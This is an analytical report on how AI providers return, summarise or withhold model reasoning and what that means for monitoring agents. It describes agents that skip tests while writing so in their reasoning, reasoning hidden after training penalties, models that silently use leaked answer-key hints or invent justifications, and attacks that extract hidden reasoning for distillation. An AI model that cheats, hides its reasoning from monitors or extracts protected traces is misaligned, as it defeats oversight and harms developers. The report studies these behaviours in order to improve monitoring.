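Its documentation includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary is more than 70 words long, for a six-word answer, and includes the line "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". Like other providers' summaries, it is written in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake it for the model's own reasoning.

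Some customers who requested summaries didn't get them. In 2025, developers complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. One received a response from o3 with 12 empty summaries. Another, using GPT-5, got summaries for roughly half of the reasoning steps. An OpenAI employee replied that o3 was known to leave out summaries under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. The company had improved the process for GPT-5, but according to a later reply about GPT-5.2, occasional empty summaries were still to be expected.

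The problem is worst for customers who run agents, because agents do nearly all their work through tools, and these customers most need a monitor. A forum thread can't show how common the gaps are, because people with working summaries have no reason to post. There have also been other failures. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, for example, a user called JD42 reported that the "concise" summary setting had stopped returning anything.

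In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* told customers to request the encrypted copy of the reasoning if OpenAI was not storing their conversations. By November, OpenAI included the copy in such conversations automatically. When OpenAI does store the conversation, the customer can refer to the previous response by its ID, so the reasoning does not have to leave OpenAI's servers.

### Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral

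Google returns only the answer unless the customer turns on what Google calls thought summaries. Its *Gemini thinking*, in an August 2026 version covering the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, explains how to do this. Google charges for the full reasoning behind the summaries. Another version, for a newer interface that was still on trial in May 2026, includes a sample response to a logic puzzle. The reasoning took 297 tokens and the answer 171, so reasoning made up 63% of the output.

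In the newer interface, every reasoning step comes with an encrypted "signature", even if the model has barely reasoned. Google requires signatures even at its lowest reasoning level. The summary may be missing because the request was too simple, the customer turned summaries off, or the reasoning took the form of an image. Here too, summaries have sometimes gone missing for no obvious reason. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had stopped including them in responses sent all at once but still included them in responses sent in pieces.

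xAI, the developer of Grok, provides summaries for Grok 4.7. xAI's *Reasoning*, updated on 23 November 2026, shows a request for the speed of a projectile fired from a cliff, and the sample code receives a summary without any setting that asks for one. The summary goes through the calculation step by step and even includes the sentence "Yes, that makes sense." Customers also get an encrypted copy with every response through xAI's main interface. An older interface has no field for it.

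A customer who buys access to a model through a company other than its developer may get something different. Google's *Reasoning for Grok Models* covers Grok 4.1 Fast, which Google sells through its cloud service. The response has no field for reasoning, only a count of the tokens. Oracle also sells Grok models, and its *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* announces reasoning summaries for a Grok coding model. So what a monitor receives depends on the model's developer, its version and the service that delivers it.

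The API for Muse Spark, Meta's hosted model, follows the format of OpenAI's. Meta provides a prompt that developers can paste into their coding agent to make it request both a summary and the encrypted reasoning. ReqLLM, an independent software library, also offers the summary as an option and sends the encrypted reasoning back on later turns, according to its guide, *Meta Model API*. Meta's *Build with Muse Spark* confirms that reasoning tokens appear in the usage figures.

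The French company Mistral is the exception. If the customer sets the reasoning effort to "high", Mistral includes what it calls a full thinking chunk before the answer. The word "full" suggests that the chunk contains the raw reasoning rather than a summary. If the customer sets it to "none", Mistral leaves the chunk out, although the model may still reason minimally.

### Open-weight models, at home and hosted

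An open-weight model produces its reasoning and its answer as one stream of tokens, with markers between them. When customers run it on their own computers, no other company handles that text before they see it. This is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss and of the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen (from Alibaba), Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and GLM (from Z.ai). A provider can switch from raw reasoning to summaries on its own servers, but not on a copy that someone has already downloaded.

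The operator still has to save the reasoning text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to remove earlier reasoning from the context once the model has given a final answer. Software that keeps only the current context will therefore lose the reasoning unless it writes a separate log.

Many customers use open-weight models through a hosting service because large models need expensive hardware. The host can return the raw reasoning, summarise it or drop it, just as a closed provider can. If the host doesn't return the full reasoning, the customer has the option of running the model elsewhere because the weights are open.

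OpenAI asks hosts of gpt-oss to return the raw reasoning in its own field unless the request excludes it. It also extended its API format so that a response can hold both raw reasoning and a summary. OpenAI's own hosted models don't return raw reasoning.

OpenAI also asks developers not to show the raw reasoning to their users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, as it does in ChatGPT, where the summariser also blocks harmful content. A company that runs gpt-oss can follow this advice and still give its monitor the raw text.

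Mistral also hosts GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and says the model's responses always contain a thinking chunk, whatever the effort setting. GLM-5.3 therefore returns reasoning more consistently through Mistral than Mistral's own smaller models do.

The table shows what each provider returns. "By arrangement" means that a customer gets access through a special agreement. A few outside evaluators have had access on other terms.

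| Provider and models | Returned by default | The most a customer can obtain | Raw reasoning by arrangement | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and later | Empty field and encrypted copy | Summary and encrypted copy | "In rare cases" for Claude 4 models, as of October 2025 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | No summary; an encrypted copy if OpenAI doesn't store the conversation | Summary and encrypted copy, possibly after verification | None known | November 2026 |
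| Google, Gemini 3 series | The answer, usually with an encrypted signature | Summary and encrypted signature | None known | May and August 2026 |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | Encrypted copy, and a summary in xAI's sample code | Summary and encrypted copy | None known | November 2026 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | At least a count of reasoning tokens | Summary and encrypted copy | None known | Undated |
| Mistral, own models | Depends on the effort setting | "Full thinking chunk" at high effort | Apparently not needed | Undated |
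| GLM-5.3 hosted by Mistral | Thinking chunk | Thinking chunk | Apparently not needed | Undated |
| gpt-oss on a host that follows OpenAI's advice | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning | Not needed | Undated |
| Any open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning | Not needed | Not applicable |

Anthropic's phrase "rare cases" comes from older documentation. In October 2025, Anthropic invited customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. The company didn't say who would qualify or what the access would cost.

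### How the defaults changed

Providers that withhold reasoning started doing so at different times. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, showing its reasoning in full and publishing the model's parameters. For a few months after that, it looked as if closed providers might also show full reasoning. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and its API returned the full reasoning.

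Anthropic switched to reasoning summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning, so OpenAI could include that model in its monitorability comparison later that year.

Google first removed the raw reasoning from its API but left it visible in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Around the time of its annual developer conference in May 2025, it replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio with summaries and added the same summaries to the API.

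The AI Studio users were angry at losing the raw reasoning, which they had used to find out why a prompt failed. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* (2025) quotes one who could no longer diagnose problems without it. According to VentureBeat, the visible reasoning had been one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Google employees answered the complaints in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. One reply, which VentureBeat attributes to the product manager Logan Kilpatrick, called the summary "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model still reasoned in full and performed no worse. This addressed concerns about the quality of the responses, but didn't help people who wanted to read the reasoning. Kilpatrick accepted that some uses require the raw text, and said that Google could explore bringing it back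 to AI Studio. He also said that raw reasoning might become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models take on more complex work. In another reply, a Google employee conceded that the summaries weren't detailed enough for debugging. In August 2026, Google's documentation still described only summaries.

In 2026, Anthropic made the empty field its default. A developer who always used the latest Claude model and kept the default settings would have received full reasoning, then a summary, then nothing, all within little more than a year. OpenAI's API already left reasoning out by default in May 2025, when it returned an empty summary with the joke about atoms because none had been requested.

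Some changes have let customers see more. xAI now provides summaries for its main model, and Anthropic's progress notes give people watching an agent more to read than an empty field would. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model for agents that manage a person's schedule and files. Its weights are open, so users can read its raw reasoning, which Meta withholds for Muse Spark.

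## Why providers withhold reasoning, and the arguments against it

When OpenAI decided in September 2024 not to show o1's raw reasoning, it said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, but not how much each counted. It admitted that the decision had disadvantages and said it would partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. Providers also argue that raw reasoning can contain harmful material. These reasons don't all justify the same restrictions.

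### The monitoring argument

OpenAI argues that a monitor needs reasoning the model was free to write in any form, so the developer can't train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users. Reasoning without this training may be unfit to show users, so OpenAI concluded that they shouldn't see it.

Showing customers raw reasoning could push a provider to train its model in a way that makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Suppose customers could see the reasoning of the agent that skipped its tests. One posts a screenshot of "This should skip all tests", and a newspaper writes about it. The company's lawyers worry that the sentence could be used in a lawsuit, and managers want such sentences to stop. The quickest way is to lower the reward for reasoning that looks bad. The model learns to leave the sentence out but may go on skipping tests, as OpenAI's penalised agent did,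 and the company's own monitor can't find the plan either. Korbak and colleagues had this kind of pressure in mind when they declined to recommend for or against showing reasoning to users.

The experiments on obfuscation support only the last step of the argument. The earlier steps are predictions about how companies behave, and a company can refuse to train on the reasoning text no matter how many complaints it gets. It can also show a summary, as OpenAI recommended in 2025, so the argument doesn't justify returning an empty reasoning field.

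Anthropic briefly took the opposite approach. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that users could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning. The company said it hadn't applied its usual character training to that text, and warned that it might seem detached and include wrong or half-baked ideas. So a company can publish raw reasoning without first polishing its tone. However, Anthropic switched to summaries with its next generation of models three months later, too soon to show whether complaints would have changed its training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest when OpenAI monitored several models through their reasoning, but the models also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show whether visibility had an effect.

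Open-weight developers provide a longer test of the argument, with mixed results so far. DeepSeek put some direct pressure on R1's reasoning, as the argument predicts. But it did so before releasing R1, so public complaints can't have been the cause, though the company may have had future readers in mind.

OpenAI's open-weight models are evidence against the prediction. OpenAI warns that the raw reasoning of gpt-oss may contain harmful content, which suggests it didn't train the models to make their reasoning presentable. The smaller gpt-oss model was also easy to monitor before Yong and colleagues retrained it. Two developers are too few to settle the question. Better evidence would come from a developer whose published reasoning had caused a scandal, if outsiders could see how it trained its next model.

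Hiding reasoning from the public also hasn't kept it out of training. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed some of their models' reasoning to graders, although customers couldn't see it. Astra became harder to monitor even though its raw reasoning was never public. Publishing reasoning might even help, because outsiders could compare a new model's reasoning with its predecessor's and notice if admissions of cheating had disappeared.

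Anthropic raised a more speculative concern in 2025, that a model might start to hide some of its thoughts if it learns during training that they will be displayed, even if nobody penalises it. But a model could just as well learn that its developer's monitor reads its reasoning, so hiding the text from customers wouldn't remove the problem.

### Distillation

Distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. The dispute is about adversarial distillation, in which a developer copies another company's model without permission. Raw reasoning gives the new model more to imitate than an answer alone, because it includes the steps, with their mistakes and corrections. The Frontier Model Forum lists the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent forms of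 adversarial distillation.

Several developers reported campaigns against their models in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Google complained of such attacks around the same time, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The September figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

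| Developer and date of report | Whom it accused | Scale | Was reasoning a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Unnamed companies and researchers | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign | Apparently |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Yes, in a later phase of Moonshot's campaign |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts | Yes |
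| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, possibly among others | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users | Yes |

These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have a commercial interest in the matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators neither broke the company's encryption nor accessed stored conversations. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. China has also rejected the general accusation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

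OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment to find out how much raw reasoning adds. OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained model, called students, on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer normally sees. OpenAI then tested both on cybersecurity.

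OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish press report, says that after supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the student trained on summaries. After some further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when the students could use the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting raw reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills.

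This is fairly weak support for withholding raw reasoning, since a rival that does its own reinforcement learning could often do as well or better with summaries. It doesn't support withholding summaries, because neither student learned from final answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether removing the summary would have made a difference. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model because only OpenAI has the raw reasoning.

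OpenAI has also said that distillation no longer depends on extracting reasoning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee in which the company said Chinese actors had "moved beyond" such extraction to methods that combine artificially generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

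Much of what distillers want is also in text that a provider can't hide. VentureBeat reports that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint and concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. An agent's tool calls have to reach the customer, whose computer runs them. Tom's Hardware adds that some foreign actors buy conversation logs from legitimate accounts, a practice that is hard for a provider to stop.

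People go to great lengths to extract raw reasoning, so they must think it is valuable. OpenAI takes action every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation campaigns, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that this activity increased significantly over the summer of 2026. In August, independent researchers reported recovering hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the attacks stopped working after the companies responded.

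OpenAI and Anthropic say their defences have improved. In OpenAI's tests with automated attackers, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. These figures measure how much data gets out, but don't show how much weaker rivals' models become as a result.

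The companies also present distillation as a safety problem. A copied model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and OpenAI worries that training on harmless defensive work could teach skills that are also useful for attacks. This concern is legitimate and would apply even to a company with no competitors. But restrictions on distillation also protect a company's revenue, so its willingness to adopt them is weak evidence of how large it thinks the danger is.

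### Harmful content and misuse

A model may include dangerous details in its reasoning but leave them out of its answer. When Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible, it named child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as topics where this could happen. In such cases, which it expected to be rare, it encrypted the affected part of the reasoning and told the user that this part was unavailable. It didn't forbid the model to think about these topics, because such reasoning can still lead to a harmless answer.

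That policy is a good argument against hiding all the reasoning because a few passages are dangerous. The plan to skip the tests contains nothing about weapons or abuse, so a customer would have been able to read it. But filters make mistakes, and a harmful passage can't be recalled once it gets through.

Filtering also doesn't deal with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic warned in 2025 that attackers could use visible reasoning to develop better ones. For example, if the reasoning shows which part of a request made the model refuse, an attacker can reword that part. Anthropic now says its summaries prevent misuse, but doesn't specify which kind. If it means jailbreaks, a summary that keeps the key ideas might still help an attacker, though probably less than the raw text would.

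Raw reasoning may reveal a developer's private instructions. This is a reason to hide it from the people using the developer's product, but not from the developer, who wrote the instructions.

User experience is a reason to hide reasoning by default, but a weak reason to make it unavailable. Anthropic expected some people to find the raw text useful and others to find it frustrating, and a setting to show or hide it could satisfy both.

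### The case for disclosure

As soon as o1 came out, customers objected to paying for text they couldn't read. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this practice frustrating. A customer billed for 5,000 reasoning tokens can't check the count or tell whether the model worked carefully or kept repeating itself.

For customers who run agents, hidden reasoning is a safety concern as well as a billing one. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that reasoning is often the first sign of an agent going wrong, and that seeing it can let customers stop the agent before it destroys something, though he accepts that reasoning isn't always reliable. His argument is strongest for misbehaviour that is hard to see in an agent's actions. A monitor can catch plain cheating from the code alone, as Ghosh's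 did.

Anthropic made part of this case in 2025, when it said that visible reasoning makes answers easier to understand and check, and that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to identify possible deception. Outside researchers can do that only with models whose reasoning they can read, so for most closed models they have to rely on the developer's findings. They can't check, for example, whether Astra's lower count of misalignment flags means that it behaved better or only that it wrote less.

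Developers also have nearly sole control over what counts as an incident. If an agent attacks another company, the victim may find traces on its own systems. But if an agent plans an attack and then drops it, the only evidence may be in its reasoning. The developer sets the monitor's threshold, decides which flags deserve a closer look, and chooses what to publish. Developers do publish embarrassing findings, including that they accidentally graded models' reasoning. Even so, when a developer reports no incidents for a month, outsiders can't tell whether none occurred or the developer decided that nothing qualified.

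Disclosure could help outsiders find problems that the developer had missed or played down, but it wouldn't let them certify that a model is safe, even if its reasoning looked harmless. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it cautioned that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning couldn't support strong claims about safety.

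### Hidden from the public or from everyone

The monitoring argument depends on public reactions, so it mainly supports hiding raw reasoning from the public. An evaluator who reads the reasoning in confidence can't cause the same widespread complaints. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for gpt-oss between the developers who run the model and their users.

Sharing reasoning privately can still put pressure on developers to make it look better. If an evaluator published how often each model's reasoning mentioned cheating, a developer could improve its result by training the model not to mention it. A regulator that fined companies for what their models wrote would create an even stronger incentive. Evaluators and regulators can reduce this pressure while still reading the reasoning. They can judge a model on what it did, use the reasoning to find and explain the behaviour, and check whether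 the reward calculation had access to the reasoning.

Distillation is a better reason to withhold raw reasoning from paying customers than from evaluators under contract, who are easy to identify. A distiller can pose as thousands of ordinary customers. Providers could limit access to businesses they have verified, but a verified business could still sell its logs.

Researchers have proposed giving customers altered reasoning instead. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, studied ways to rewrite reasoning so that it is less useful for training another model or carries a watermark that could help prove copying. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) criticises brief summaries for depriving users of valuable information. It proposes using a small model to remove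 self-talk from the reasoning and reorder the intermediate conclusions. In the paper's experiments, this disrupted distillation for student models of different sizes.

Rewritten reasoning might be enough for a customer who wants to follow a calculation, but it could leave out evidence a monitor needs. The rewrite might remove a remark like "Let's hack" as self-talk. In the test-skipping run, it could also reorder the steps so that the agent appears to have found the missing component before deciding to skip the tests.

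## What a summary keeps and what it loses

Ordinary reasoning summaries can also lose evidence, even though they aren't meant to confuse a rival. A monitor may need only one or two sentences from a very long text, and a summary meant to describe the work can easily leave them out.

### How the evidence disappears

Suppose the agent that skipped its tests had written 3,000 words of reasoning, nearly all of it honest debugging. The sentence "This should skip all tests" would account for five of those words. A summariser limited to a few hundred words will concentrate on what fills most of the text, such as the faults the agent found and the file it decided to edit. The summary can describe the work fairly and still leave out the plan to cheat.

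When the reasoning is short, there is less for a summary to leave out. In Anthropic's sample response to a question about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the summary includes every step of the calculation.

What a summary keeps also depends on the summariser's instructions. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a summariser to give the "most important conclusion or core logical outcome" of each block of reasoning. A model's passing remark that nobody will check the tests is neither, so any summariser with a similar instruction would tend to drop it. The prompt comes from research, not from a provider.

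Mistakes that don't affect the answer are often outside the main argument. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step physics solutions from three frontier models. In 24 of them, the answer was right but the working contained an error. Eight of these errors were either in an approach the model was only trying out or were fixed before the end. Seven more were in side claims, and only two broke the argument for the answer. A summary of the main argument could easily omit the 15 errors in the first two groups. It could also omit a brief thought about cheating, although the errors in this study were honest mistakes in written-up solutions.

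A summariser may also include the plan but describe it in accurate terms that sound harmless, such as "adjust the test configuration". The developer's monitor can still read the raw reasoning, but the customer's monitor receives only the summary.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a provider's summary may also remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may overstate how coherent the reasoning was, but they leave testing this to future work. A summary that presented the test-skipping agent's excuse as its real reason would mislead a monitor more than an empty field would.

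*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared a few commercial summaries with the hidden reasoning and found that one summary kept only remarks about formatting the answer. But in eight of nine cases where Claude's reasoning stated the answer before deriving it, the summary did too. The comparison used maths problems and no monitor, so it can't show how often summaries keep evidence of misbehaviour.

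Providers can change their summarisers without telling customers. Yeadon and colleagues list unannounced changes to hosted models and APIs among the possible sources of error in their experiment. If a customer's monitor starts flagging half as many runs, the customer may not be able to tell whether the agent or the summariser has changed.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) examined GPT-5.5's reasoning on logic problems that lacked a fact needed for the proof. The model correctly rejected 84 of them. The researchers had only OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning, which named the missing fact in just 34 of those cases. They concluded that the reasoning was unfaithful, but the summariser could have dropped the fact in some of the other 50.

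The same study had access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's raw reasoning, which named the missing fact in 11% of the 91 problems the model correctly rejected. A summariser can't have caused the omissions, since this reasoning was never summarised. Raw reasoning can also leave out important facts, and a summary can't reliably restore them.

### The limit on what a summary can add

Information theory makes this last point precise. Let $X$ be the task, $Z$ the raw reasoning and $S$ the summary, and let $Y$ be 1 if the run contains misbehaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The mutual information $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ measures how much someone who already knows the task can learn about $Y$ from the raw reasoning. If the summariser works from the raw reasoning alone, then

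$$I(Y;S \mid X) \le I(Y;Z \mid X)$$

The data processing inequality implies that someone with the raw reasoning can, using the best possible method, monitor a model at least as well as someone who has only the summary. This is because anyone with the raw reasoning could run the summariser themselves and read the result.

The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything in the reasoning that bears on $Y$. Even a one-word summary, "cheated" or "honest", would lose nothing relevant if it always recorded what the raw reasoning revealed about cheating.

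A summariser that is also given the agent's code might report a disabled test that is missing from the reasoning. Its summary could contain more information about the misbehaviour than the raw reasoning, but no more than the reasoning and code combined.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, connect mutual information to a monitor's accuracy. They define $\delta$ as the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, and prove that

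$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

The paper doesn't discuss summaries, but the same bound applies with the summary $S$ in place of $Z$. By the data processing inequality, the bound for $S$ can't be higher than the bound for $Z$.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all runs are bad, and that an incriminating sentence appears in the reasoning of every bad run and no innocent one. The raw reasoning then provides one bit of information about $Y$, so a perfect monitor can judge every run correctly. If the summariser keeps the sentence 60% of the time, the summary provides only about 0.40 bits. The best possible monitor is then right 80% of the time, because it has to treat every run without the sentence as innocent.

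### What the loss does to detection

Real monitors also make mistakes when they have the raw text. In another invented example, a monitor reading raw reasoning catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. The telling passage survives summarising 60% of the time. When it survives, the monitor does as well as before. When it doesn't, the bad run looks innocent and the monitor flags it only 5% of the time. The catch rate becomes

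$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

The monitor now misses 41 of every 100 bad runs instead of 5. Its g-mean², the catch rate multiplied by the share of innocent runs it does not flag, falls from 0.90 to 0.56. With these numbers, every ten-point drop in the survival rate lowers the catch rate by nine points.

The loss is smaller if the monitor can also see the agent's actions. METR's monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful secret tasks from actions and outputs, and 80% when they could also read the raw reasoning. If a summary kept the useful passage in 60% of those runs, and the monitor caught 80% of them and 52% of the rest, it would catch $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.52$, or about 69%, overall.

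Results could be worse than that average for misbehaviour that leaves little trace in the actions, which is where the monitor depends most on the passage the summary left out. A long, elaborate plan is probably more likely to reach the summary than a passing remark.

Summarising might also change the false alarm rate, which the example holds at 5%. An honest agent may consider skipping the tests and decide against it. A monitor could flag that thought as a plan, and a summary that leaves the thought out would prevent the false alarm.

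### When a shorter text helps

The data processing inequality applies to ideal monitors, but a real one may do better with less text. Anwar and colleagues identify two ways that a real monitor falls short. It may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the agent's output (the information gap), or it may fail to recognise misbehaviour even when the output is known (elicitation error). They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, for example when misleading rationalisations distract the monitor.

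A summary could reduce such errors by removing the distraction. In the AISI simulation described earlier, the monitor missed many more violations once it could read the full reasoning. If a plausible excuse in the reasoning caused this, a summary without the excuse might have helped. A summary that kept the excuse but dropped the agent's doubts about it could have misled the monitor even more than the full reasoning did.

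In the invented example, suppose a weaker monitor catches only 50% of bad runs when it reads the whole chain of thought, but 95% when it reads a short text that includes the telling passage. If that passage survives in 60% of summaries, the monitor catches 59% of bad runs from summaries, so summarising helps. If it survives in fewer than 50%, the monitor does better with the whole chain of thought.

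Shortening the text doesn't help a monitor that lacks the necessary knowledge. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws. The jury had the code, the raw reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It chose the right label ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

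In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. A summary of the faulty analysis would have repeated the mistake or hidden it.

People also find shorter reasoning easier to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning the hardest to interpret, summaries of it moderately easy, and correct reasoning generated by an algorithm the easiest. However, reasoning that is easy to follow may not reveal misbehaviour, and the study's formal tests focused on comparing R1's raw reasoning with the algorithm's.

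Someone with the raw reasoning can ask for a summary that looks specifically for signs of cheating, then check anything odd against the original. They can also give the monitor more computing power. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor watching a stronger agent improved when it could reason for longer, and improved faster if it could read the agent's chain of thought. A customer who gets only the provider's summary can still give the monitor more computing power, but can't recover a passage the summary left out.

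### What the answer leaves out

There is better evidence about a more severe loss, when a monitor sees the model's answer but none of its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Young kept the 10,506 responses in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

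| Where the hint-related words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all the hint-following responses. Of the 9,222 whose reasoning mentioned the hint, 63% left it out of the answer. The models differed widely, as the table shows for five of them. Its first two columns of figures come from Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), which used almost the same set of responses.

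| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Only the reasoning mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% | 94.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% | 19.6% |

Models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer in 38.7% of cases when the hint was a professor's opinion, and in 62.7% when it involved unauthorised access. They were more open about deferring to an expert than about using information they shouldn't have had.

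Among the models with the largest gaps, the answer was usually just a letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that option A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, and replied "C". In fewer cases, the model invented a justification. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a medical question supported one option, but its answer defended the hinted option with a detailed biological explanation that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A monitor that read only that answer would have seen a false explanation.

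Young's method has weaknesses. Some models would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. The keywords included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a one-letter answer. They also miss paraphrases, and Young considers the net effect on the gap uncertain. About 6.5% of responses reached a length limit, which may have cut off some answers, but he estimates that this changed the overall figure by at most about three percentage points.

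These results apply most directly to customers who receive an empty reasoning field. They don't measure how much a summary loses, because a summariser is meant to describe the reasoning, while the model writes its answer for the user. A summary would probably mention the hint more often than a single-letter answer does.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have tested the same monitor on both a commercial provider's summaries and the raw reasoning behind them. The closest may be *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026). According to Yeadon and colleagues, it found that the usefulness of summaries and raw reasoning for predicting whether an answer was right depended heavily on the reader's capability and whether it could see the prompt. This supports the idea that weak and strong monitors need different texts. But a reader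 can predict many wrong answers from the question's difficulty alone, so the result may not apply to detecting misbehaviour.

Developers' system cards don't seem to report how well monitors work on summaries. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare monitors that read only actions, only reasoning, or both, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention no test with summaries, and the comparisons they recommend don't include one either. METR used summaries for Claude and raw reasoning for GPT-5, but because the agents also differed, it couldn't isolate the effect of summarising.

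A direct test would start with runs whose outcome is known without reading the reasoning, such as successful runs on coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and honest runs on similar tasks. The provider would save the raw reasoning and summarise it with the summariser it uses for customers. The same monitor would then judge each run three times, once with the actions alone, once with the actions and the summary, and once with the actions and the raw reasoning. Researchers would set the threshold separately for each condition so that the monitor always flagged 5% of honest runs.

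Researchers would also need to mark the revealing passages in the raw reasoning and check which ones reached the summary. Otherwise they couldn't separate what the summariser dropped from what the agent never wrote. A fourth condition, with an excerpt of the raw reasoning the same length as the summary, would help show whether any improvement came from the summariser's choices or just from having less to read.

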